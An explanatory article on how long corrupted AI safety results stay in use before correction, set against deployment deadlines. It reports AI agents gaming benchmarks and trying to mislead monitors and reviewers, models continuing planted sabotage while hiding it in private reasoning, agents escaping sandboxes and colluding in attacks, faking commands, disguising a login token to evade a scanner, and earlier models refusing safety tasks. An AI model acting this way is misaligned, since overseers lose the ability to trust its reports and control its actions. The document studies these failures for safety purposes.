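# Correction delays and decision deadlines in automated AI safety research

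## How AI agents came to do safety research, and why time matters

AI safety research involves finding out whether an AI system will behave as its developers intend, and changing the system if it won't. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work. They designed tests for dishonesty, ran experiments on trained models, tried new training methods and debated what the results meant. AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, can now do part of this work. When agents do most of it, it is called automated safety research.

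The leading AI companies intend to rely on AI agents for safety research. Ajeya Cotra, who led grantmaking for technical AI safety at the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2024, said on the podcast of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that the public safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all give AI systems a growing part in making later AI systems safe. This approach is attractive because experienced safety researchers are scarce, and a company can run as many copies of an agent as it has chips for.

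The agents doing the research may themselves be unsafe, and an unsafe agent could corrupt the experiments that would expose it or its successor. Scientific checks such as replication and review can catch false results, but they take time. A company deciding whether to deploy a new system may not have enough time for them.

### Agent N and Agent N+1

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, describe the plan in a form simple enough to reason about. They treat AI development as a sequence of agents, each more capable than the one before. Many copies of the current agent, Agent N, work alongside human researchers on ways to align its successor, Agent N+1, which means getting the successor to pursue the goals its developers intend. All this research feeds into a safety assessment: an overall judgement, built from many results, of how likely the next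 system is to be dangerous. Bowkis and colleagues give it a precise form,

P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence),

where a scheming agent is one that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. The estimate has to be calibrated, so that when such assessments put the probability at 95%, they turn out right about 95% of the time. On paper the assessment might be a formal safety case or a risk report, or simply one person's verdict on a pile of experiments. If the estimate is good enough, the company deploys Agent N+1, and Agent N+1 joins the workforce that assesses Agent N+2.

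The scheme depends on Agent 0 being trustworthy. Agent 0 supplies the evidence about whether Agent 1 can be trusted, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on. The hope is that each step up in capability is small enough for the weaker agent to handle the research. In the early stages, people still choose the research directions and put the assessment together. Bowkis and colleagues sketch a later stage in which the agents invent their own metrics and increasingly write the assessments, while people act more like a funding body reading reports from its grantees. A mistake at any step carries forward. If a company wrongly clears a misaligned Agent N+1, that agent then produces the evidence on Agent N+2.

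Sabotage is the deliberate corruption of research by the agent doing it. It can deprive a safety assessment of evidence or lead the research to a false conclusion. In the first case, an agent might leave tasks half finished or pick experiments that lead nowhere. Cotra describes misaligned systems that willingly help make AI more capable but contribute nothing useful on safety. A company in that position has too little evidence when it makes its decision, but it has a fair chance of noticing. In the second case, the agent might doctor a dataset or secretly build a test to miss the problem. The company then has a corrupted result, which is evidence that sabotage has made false or misleading.

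Honest mistakes can leave the company with the same false belief. Bowkis and colleagues set sabotage aside and argue that automated research could still produce compelling and catastrophically misleading safety assessments. One of their reasons is that developers train agents on human approval, so the mistakes that remain tend to be those human reviewers are worst at spotting. Another is that the agents share weights and training data. Ten papers may each suggest that Agent N+1 is safe but all rely on the same mistaken assumption, which would make them much weaker evidence together than they appear. In most fields, repeated work eventually exposes such mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment researchers can count on this, because the field lacks safe feedback loops.

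### What the agents can already do

Two experiments from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, give the best picture so far. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the earlier one, from April 2026, which concerns weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model teaches a stronger one, and the researcher tries to get the strong model to outperform its teacher. This stands in for a future in which people have to supervise systems smarter than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers, from 0 if it only matches its teacher to 1 if it reaches its best possible performance.

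Two human researchers spent seven days refining four promising methods from earlier work and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Each copy started with a slightly different hint and could post findings to a shared forum.

That number makes the agents' results look somewhat better than they were. Their best method carried over well to mathematics (0.94) and less well to coding (0.47), and their second-best made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement, though it thought this might be because the trial was early and crude and tested only one idea. Some of the agents also gamed the scoring. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem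 was usually correct, so it skipped the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer every time. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries. It suggested that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from producing ideas to evaluating them.

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, moved on to problems closer to everyday safety work. They chose ten familiar alignment failures that public benchmarks can measure and assigned five agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, to each. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitoring model then checked the code for forbidden shortcuts. If the code passed, the agent trained a small open model for about half an hour on a single chip, and a separate program scored it. The agent repeated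 this cycle for up to 48 hours or until progress stalled.

For each benchmark the score was the fraction of the available improvement that the method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks for each failure with a geometric mean, so a method that scored zero on any one benchmark scored zero overall. A model that starts at 0.4 and ends at 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1. The best methods closed between a quarter of the gap and nearly all of it.

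| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Makes false statements under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in an adversarial disguise | 67% |
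| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently where it should signal doubt | 39% |
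| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 human researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. The difference in cost may matter more to a company. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150.

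Another trial came very close to Agent N working on Agent N+1. Claude Sonnet 5 had to fix all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best scored 65% on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after full production training.

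Chen and colleagues confirmed that the agents cheated here too, in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 cases the agent simply reran the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten it made training data that imitated the benchmark's format while trying to get past the monitor, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan (a few cases fell into more than one category). None of the 39 became a reported result. The agent knowingly broke the rules, but it seems to have been aiming for a high score, and there was no sign that it was trying to make an unsafe model look safe. Its behaviour therefore fits neither honest error nor sabotage in the usual sense. But if one of the disguised methods had got through, anyone relying on the result would have been misled in much the same way.

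All of this work was on problems where a benchmark can show whether a fix works. Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly for being safer to automate, and they do not expect the results to carry over automatically to open-ended research. A safety assessment depends heavily on judgements that no benchmark can settle, such as how much a small model's good behaviour reveals about a large one. Even on the problems with benchmarks, the agents produced far more methods than people could check by rerunning them.

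### Whether they would sabotage it

Cheating for points shows that agents will break rules, but it is little evidence of whether they would undermine safety research on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has tested for that directly. An earlier study, the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), found no clear sabotage by three Claude models or by OpenAI's GPT-5. AISI's larger follow-up, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, published on 27 April 2026, covered four Claude models: pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, along with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

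Kirk and colleagues put each of the four models in the role of a research agent inside an AI company and let it carry out whole tasks without human help. The 297 scenarios varied in the purpose of the research, the method, and whether the work threatened the continued operation of the model doing it. Other language models graded the transcripts, and people reviewed what the graders flagged. The evaluation found no unprompted sabotage by any of the four. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused a safety task, though earlier models often had. All four sometimes completed tasks only in part.

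In a second test, the testers generated transcripts in which an agent had begun to sabotage its research, cut them off partway, and had each model continue as if the earlier work were its own. A trustworthy model would flag the damage and repair it. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its private reasoning discussed it while its visible output presented the work as benign, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI has no explanation for the difference. The situation is artificial, but a company that runs several models together could easily hand one model's unfinished work to another.

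The first test found no sabotage in 297 scenarios. Even on the generous assumption that the scenarios are independent trials and resemble real work, this rules out only sabotage rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a programme the size of Anthropic's August study, which had 1,601 methods, could contain 16 corrupted results. The assumption is also doubtful because all four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real deployment data when the testers asked them to, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from December, adds that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The April evaluation is therefore decent evidence against frequent, blatant sabotage by those four models, but it does not rule out a low rate and is not evidence about their successors.

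### Crunch time

Whether a low rate is tolerable depends on how long people have to find the corrupted results. That time may be shortest during "crunch time", the usual name for the period between the automation of AI research and the arrival of AI too powerful to control. Cotra discussed this period in an interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, recorded in October 2025 and published in February 2026. At its start, AI systems do most or all of the work of improving AI, and progress that might otherwise have taken a decade or more could arrive within a year or two. Estimates of its length here are one well-informed forecaster's judgement, not measurements. Cotra's default is about 12 months, though she also mentions windows of two years and even six. Wiblin, who interviewed her, summarises her view as "perhaps a year or less".

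The companies plan to spend crunch time directing AI labour towards safety. Cotra is fairly optimistic about the idea, but she thinks it could fail in several ways. It requires a period when AI systems are useful but still controllable, and people have to notice when that period starts. The period also has to last at least six months or so, because if a system went from useful to uncontrollable in days or weeks, there would be no time to use it. AI systems could also become superb at AI research while they are still poor at everything else, including safety research. Or they could be misaligned, and the safeguards too weak to get honest work out of them.

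She thinks the most likely failure is instead that companies under pressure from competitors will not redirect much labour to safety. A firm with the equivalent of 100,000 brilliant workers might put 100 of them on it. Partly for that reason, she would rather see society stretch the transition to ten years or longer.

Adding more agents would not recover all of the lost time. Cotra points out that a hard theoretical problem may need several insights, each building on the last, so even a hundred agents working in parallel would have to reach them in order. Verifying every output also slows a company's research.

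Suppose an agent corrupts a result in the second month of a 12-month window, and replication would expose it in the fourteenth. By the ordinary standards of science, the system has worked, because the false result was eventually corrected. But by then the company has already cleared Agent N+1, partly because of that result, and Agent N+1 is working on the assessment of Agent N+2.

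## Correction latency: how long a false result stays in use

In that example, replication exposes the false result in the fourteenth month, but the company may keep making decisions with it until someone works out what went wrong, redoes the work and tells everyone who built on it. Correction latency, written L, is the average time from the production of a corrupted result until decision makers stop relying on it, counting only results that someone eventually corrects.

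For any one of those results, the time in use is the sum of four delays:

time in use = noticing + diagnosis + repair + notification

Noticing lasts from the day an agent produces the false result until someone suspects it is wrong. Diagnosis lasts until they know what is wrong, and repair lasts until they have a sound result to replace it. Notification lasts until the correction has reached everyone who relied on the false result.

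Bowkis and colleagues mention a mistake that shows how these delays add up. A research agent might save a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. A model that sees the file name may learn what the test is for and behave well because of it. Suppose this happens and, in week 1 of an invented timeline, the agent reports no sign of scheming. In week 9 another team runs a similar test and gets a worse result. By week 11 they have traced the difference to the file name, and by week 12 they have rerun the test under a neutral name and found that the model does scheme.

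The original finding is now refuted. But other agents have already reused the faulty test on three more models, a researcher has picked a training method because it scored well on that test, and the draft safety assessment still lists the original result as evidence. Nobody removes it until week 18. The result is in use for 17 weeks (8 + 2 + 1 + 6), and for the last six the company has the correct answer in its files. This is an honest mistake, but correcting a sabotaged result requires the same four steps.

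The company could have done better by sending a warning in week 9, before anyone understood the problem. Decision makers would then have stopped relying on the result after 8 weeks. The drawback of doing this routinely is that some suspect results will turn out to be fine, and the programme will have gone without them for a while.

### Results that nobody ever corrects

L excludes corrupted results that stay in use permanently. The catchable share, q, accounts for these by measuring the share of corrupted results that the programme's checks would correct if they had unlimited time. For example, a 1% sabotage rate would produce 16 corrupted results in a programme the size of Anthropic's August study. If q were 0.75, the checks would eventually correct 12 of them, and the other four would stay in use permanently.

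Looking at L alone can be quite misleading. Imagine that the checks catch only eight crude cases, after two weeks each, so that L is two weeks. The company then adds a slower kind of replication, which catches four subtle cases after 50 weeks each. The new average is

L = (8 × 2 + 4 × 50) / 12 = 18 weeks.

Correction latency is nine times as long, even though the only change is that the programme has become better at finding sabotage. A short latency may only mean that the checks miss everything that is hard to detect.

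While a false result is still in use, it is also hard to tell whether correction will come late or never. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves that physicists widely accepted, without evidence, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. In 1880, physicists would have seemed to have no means of catching the mistake. So q describes a particular set of checks, and a new kind of experiment can raise it, but a company deciding whether to deploy a system next month has to work with the checks it has.

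### How long human science takes

Science has long records of its own corrections, mostly retractions. Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013), in *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?*, examined 2,047 retracted biomedical articles and found that the average time from publication to retraction was about 33 months. The average was 50 months for articles published up to 2002 and 24 months for later ones. Journals may have become faster, but Steen and colleagues note that some recent articles that deserve retraction had not yet been identified. Anyone measuring L in a young research programme would face the same problem, because the slowest corrections are missing from the data until they happen.

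Falsified papers can take longer to retract when a senior researcher is implicated. In *Falsified Papers in High-Impact Journals Were Slow to Retract and Indistinguishable From Nonfraudulent Papers*, Trikalinos, Evangelou and Ioannidis (2008) found that the median time to retraction was 28 months overall, 79 months when a senior researcher was implicated, and 22 months when none was.

Corrections can come much faster when many people read the research. For research on COVID-19, Science Chronicle (2025) reports a median time to retraction of 139 days for journal articles and 29 days for preprints, which are manuscripts posted before peer review. Readers could comment on a preprint as soon as it appeared, so other scientists and journalists often had a warning before any formal retraction. But few research questions get as many readers as COVID-19 did, and an internal experiment at an AI company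 may get one or two.

These figures run from publication to retraction, so they combine noticing, diagnosis and repair. In some cases the repair is clearly the slow part. *Weekend reads* (2022), a weekly digest from Retraction Watch, a site that tracks retractions, lists two papers by a group of nutrition researchers that journals retracted more than three years after outside critics had alerted the editors. In another case on the site, an author asked a JAMA journal to retract a paper on oxycodone, and Retraction Watch reports that the journal refused because it saw no "falsification". A company can move faster because it can order a rerun, but its managers have reasons to delay if the result lets a product go out on time.

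Retraction data doesn't cover false results that no one has checked. To find those, researchers have to repeat experiments, which can take years. *Challenges for Assessing Replicability in Preclinical Cancer Biology* (Errington et al., 2021) describes a project that set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers and managed 50, from 23 papers. None of the 193 experiments was described in enough detail for the project team to design a repeat without asking the original researchers for more information. An AI research programme should do better, because it can log every command and file. But as the cancer project shows, q depends on whether anyone can run the check at all.

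Researchers often keep citing a finding after it fails to replicate. *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (Hardwicke et al., 2021) covers four psychology findings that large multi-laboratory replications strongly contradicted. Favourable citations fell only a little afterwards, and most papers that cited the original study did not mention the replication. *Nonreplicable Publications Are Cited More Than Replicable Ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) covers papers tested in three large replication projects in psychology, economics and general science. The papers that failed to replicate had more citations than those that replicated, and the gap did not close once the failures were public. Only 12% of later citations of the failed findings acknowledged the failure.

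Citations are a loose measure of reliance, since authors cite papers out of habit, but this is still good evidence that notification is not automatic. Retraction is a stronger signal than a failed replication, but it can also fail to reach the people who need it. In May 2025, a Springer Nature journal published a paper claiming that ChatGPT greatly improves students' learning. According to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*, other authors had cited the paper hundreds of times by the time the journal retracted it.

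AI agents can keep a false result in use for longer. An article in the AI Incident Database describes a test in which the medical researcher Weikuan Gu and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running the now well-outdated GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Its answers drew on retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. A company could give its agents an up-to-date list of retractions, but it would need an equivalent list for its own internal results. The agents in Anthropic's August study began by reading the literature, and an agent that starts from a false result can produce new results that are wrong for the same reason.

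### Results that a machine can check

Mathematics is close to the best case for fast correction. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with full or partial solutions to 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

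That correction took a day from publication. It may have taken closer to 19 days from production, since one of the withdrawn manuscripts has 18 September in its folder name. Both times are much shorter than the 33 months for biomedical retractions, or the 24 years one mathematician took to withdraw a preprint, in a case Retraction Watch listed in 2022. The correction was helped by the dependent papers being in the same public collection, which let OpenAI withdraw all three together.

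Within days OpenAI had revised another fourteen manuscripts. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, regard this as normal for research at this level. Then a team that included the Stanford mathematician Shurui Liu ran its own checking agent on eleven of the preprints. Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that the agent found mistakes in every one, all of which OpenAI's model had overlooked. That count does not show how many of the mistakes were load-bearing, meaning that correcting them would change a decision that relied on the paper. Eleven papers are also too few to estimate how many serious errors remain in the other 711.

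Liu gives another example that bears on the catchable share. Three leading AI systems reviewed a number theory paper over twelve rounds and found no error. The team's checking agent then found one, even though it ran on an older model than some of the reviewers. It has one agent propose possible errors and another test whether they are real. After the first few clean reviews, further rounds by the same systems were probably adding little, whereas a different method of checking helped.

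About 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, but the three it withdrew did not. A small trusted program in Lean checks every step, and a proof with a sign error will normally fail. This shortens the time to notice a mistake in the proof itself to roughly the time the computer needs to run the check.

People still have to make sure that the computer has checked the right theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates this with two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false. This mistake would be noticed quickly, because no one could prove the statement. It would be easier to miss a statement that has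 a valid proof but is weaker than the one in the paper.

By the Xena blog's count, about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's release have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only an intermediate result, Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had described the code only as accompanying the papers, but a reader who assumed that the code checked the main result would have been wrong in these cases. As of mid-November, nobody had systematically compared the statements in the code with those in the papers, although the blog's author had no reason to think the comparison would turn up failures.

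Such comparisons can take a lot of work. Axiom Math's machine-checked classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the ones describing the sporadic groups. Inadequate hardware can also delay a check. When Anthropic asked the same author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, and the check had to wait until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores.

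Even where a machine can check every step of a proof, a fair number of errors get in when people write the formal statement to be proved. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians translated 50 theorems into Lean by hand and reviewed the translations. AI models then found mistakes in 11, which the team fixed before release. For another seven theorems, the models found that the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. FormalConjectures, a larger collection with 3,604 statements, had accepted 511 fixes to faulty translations by October 2026.

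In safety research, a program can confirm that a model scored 0.9 on an honesty benchmark, but not that the benchmark measures honesty.

Errors also spread when results build on one another. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's solution to Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers depends on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when they wrote. Mathematicians can trace these links because papers state their assumptions. The links are harder to trace in a safety assessment, since a result may have influenced it only because someone decided not to run another test after seeing that result.

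### Results that need an expert

Bowkis and colleagues borrow a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as mathematical proofs, have clear criteria for success and answers that experts reliably agree on. Fuzzy tasks lack these, though people can still judge some of them easily, such as whether a photograph contains a bus. The fuzzy tasks that matter here are "hard to supervise", meaning that human judgement about them is systematically flawed. Alignment research has many of these, because researchers can't safely test whether a deployed model will do harm and have to rely on substitutes such as honesty tests.

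More review time may not help much with these tasks. If reviewers share a wrong idea of what a good honesty test looks like, a second week of reading won't correct it, and they will catch fewer errors than the same number of independent reviewers would. Such shared mistakes would lower q as well as lengthen L.

Two trials in ordinary AI research show how much can depend on having the right expert available. In *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. In October, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reported a test in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol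 achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their findings.

Both trials are small, and newer models are better at this kind of work. But the checkers in both had an unusual advantage. Kirgis and colleagues could consult people who had already thought hard about the same questions, and Epoch AI could compare the result against the human method's score. A reader with only the agents' write-ups would have needed much longer to notice that something was wrong. Reviewers of a safety assessment will often be in this position, because they need the research when nobody has already done it.

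There is one direct test of how well expert reviewers detect deliberate corruption. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that human reviewers with 90 minutes per project did little better than chance at telling sabotaged research from honest research. The reviewers had far less time than the definition of q allows, which is unlimited.

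One person spending 90 minutes on each of the 1,601 methods in Anthropic's August study would need about 2,400 hours, or 60 working weeks, to review them all once. Unless a company hires more reviewers or checks only the results that matter most, a corrupted result near the back of the queue will wait more than a year before anyone can notice it.

### Delays inside AI companies

AI companies have not published a series of dated corrections to their safety research. The nearest evidence comes from incidents in which the companies' own agents breached security. These incidents show how quickly companies noticed the breaches and how quickly they told others, but the timings do not give a value for L because the incidents did not involve corrupted results.

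In 2026 OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. By 26 May they were making some edits under an administrator's name. The public heard about it in early September, more than three months later. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, writes that OpenAI seems to have known for many months before it disclosed the incident. If so, much of the delay came after OpenAI already knew. An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the company did not tell the Australian government until September.

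OpenAI was also slow to notice the best-known incident, in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, focused on the week of 7 to 13 July and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had been communicating, and that 700 of them had worked together on the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board in less than a week. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called it "madness" that no one detected or stopped this while it was happening.

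The diagnosis took longer still. METR published its investigation on 26 August, about six weeks after the week it had studied. As Moody recounts, the agents had worked out a general way to reconstruct the answer to any task in the test. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the investigation, had assumed the more obvious explanation, that they wanted to steal the answers to their tasks. A company that stopped at the first plausible explanation would have fixed the wrong problem. The records were also not fully reliable, because in about 7% of the transcripts an agent had pretended to run one command while running another.

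Detection can also depend on luck. In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, an agent created fake identities to get malicious code into a public software project. The institute's first alert came from the agent's use of Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Without Tor, the agent might have continued for longer before anyone noticed.

OpenAI has since set itself a much faster standard. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Mowshowitz quotes the company's estimate that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. If OpenAI meets these targets, it will respond faster once a problem is flagged, but the targets don't cover how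 long the monitor takes to flag a problem or whether it misses one. The system also looks for things like unauthorised access and data theft, and a research agent could quietly choose a poor test without doing either.

Training mistakes are closer to the kind of error that matters for a safety assessment. Developers catch some of them in time. Anthropic, for example, had to return to an earlier point in the training of its Mythos model after what Mowshowitz describes as a rather bad alignment mistake. Other mistakes reach users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, and it began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that its pre-release tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company noticed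 the problem so soon because a very large number of people were using the model and many complained.

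## Whether a deployment decision can be taken back

In the invented timeline of the badly named test file, decision makers stopped relying on the false result in week 18. If the company had to decide in week 15 whether to deploy the model, the correction would arrive three weeks late. The mistake would do fairly little damage if the company could still withdraw the model and the model had done nothing harmful in the meantime. If the company couldn't withdraw it, the correction would come too late to help.

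The decision deadline, T, is the time from the start of a research programme to the decision that relies on it, which is 15 weeks in this example. How much a late correction matters depends on whether the company could have moved the date and how much of the decision it can reverse later.

### Where deadlines come from

No company can postpone a physical deadline. The clearest example is the end of crunch time, when an AI system becomes too powerful to control. After that, a corrected safety result can't help anyone decide whether to build the system. Nobody knows the date in advance, so a company could miss the deadline without realising.

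Laws can also impose dates and conditions. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) explains how the company's safety practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU AI Act. A U.S. executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

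Thirty days is enough to run many tests on a finished model, but not to correct much of the research behind it. Even for the retracted COVID-19 preprints, whose median time to retraction was an unusually short 29 days, a 30-day window would have closed before about half of the retractions.

Some deadlines come from competition with rivals. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. At this pace, a company would release nine or ten models in the 17 weeks that the faulty test stayed in use. T may be longer than two weeks for each model, because research on one model can begin long before the previous one comes out. But related models probably share some of their safety evidence, so one corrupted result could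 affect several releases before anyone corrects it.

A company can ignore a competitive deadline, but it may lose customers or influence. Rivals could remove some of the pressure by slowing down together. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause at a staff meeting, though Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement with competitors may be difficult. OpenAI also says it will push for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

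Self-imposed deadlines, such as launch dates and internal milestones, are the easiest to move. OpenAI moved several in 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its latest models intended for deployment. The company was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

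OpenAI acknowledged that these pauses substantially delayed its research, but they did not stop it from releasing products. Mowshowitz quotes Altman saying that the August slowdown would affect releases further in the future, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. The pauses followed security breaches and warnings about dangerous capabilities, which are much stronger reasons to stop than a suspicion that one safety experiment was wrong. Nothing in these cases suggests that OpenAI would have paused for such a suspicion.

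It's often hard to tell which kind of deadline a company faces. A launch date may look self-imposed even though the company chose it to beat a competitor. One practical test is to ask what would happen if the launch were delayed by a month, and who would have to agree to the delay.

### What a company can undo

Stopping a model prevents it from doing anything more, but undoing its work means finding and fixing what it has already changed, which usually takes much longer.

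OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, a model needs a safety review of both itself and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage. An internal advisory group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

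A decision to start a larger training run is the easiest to reverse, at least in principle. A company can stop the run and return to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved earlier in training. It loses the time and computing power spent since then. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes the company's central system for stopping research jobs, model output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

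Reaching that decision can take much longer. On 20 September, before OpenAI announced Control Room, an agent in a training run found a gap in its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. In *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, Stan (2026) reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued for roughly two and a half hours before employees shut it down manually.

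OpenAI decided not to resume training that model. This completely reversed the training decision itself, though it meant abandoning the model after an 11-day pause. But OpenAI couldn't take back the questions the agent had already sent. Training is easy to reverse only while the model stays contained. The attack on Hugging Face in July had gone much further, and 日本時事新聞 reports that the main model involved was a research model OpenAI had no plans to release.

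This is a good reason to check safety before training as well as before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment when a model reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability, and during development when it reaches "Critical". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. That would add an earlier deadline for some of the safety research.

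A model has more ways to cause lasting changes once it is used inside the company. At OpenAI, such a model can reach the internet, internal Slack messages, source code and parts of the company's infrastructure. Staff can withdraw access quickly, but any code the model has written may already be running.

OpenAI had to pause access to a model during limited internal use because it behaved in ways that the company's existing tests had missed. The model was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one case in which a scanner blocked the model after detecting a login token. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and put them back together when its program ran.

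OpenAI then built new tests from the failures and trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions. It also added a monitor that judges a whole session instead of each action separately. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

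OpenAI could not undo everything the model had done. During a test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, the model was told to post its results only to Slack. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the restricted environment it worked in, and then published its method on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cited the method, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The method worked, so the copying did little harm. But if the result had been corrupted, closing the original post would not have fixed the six entries that cited it.

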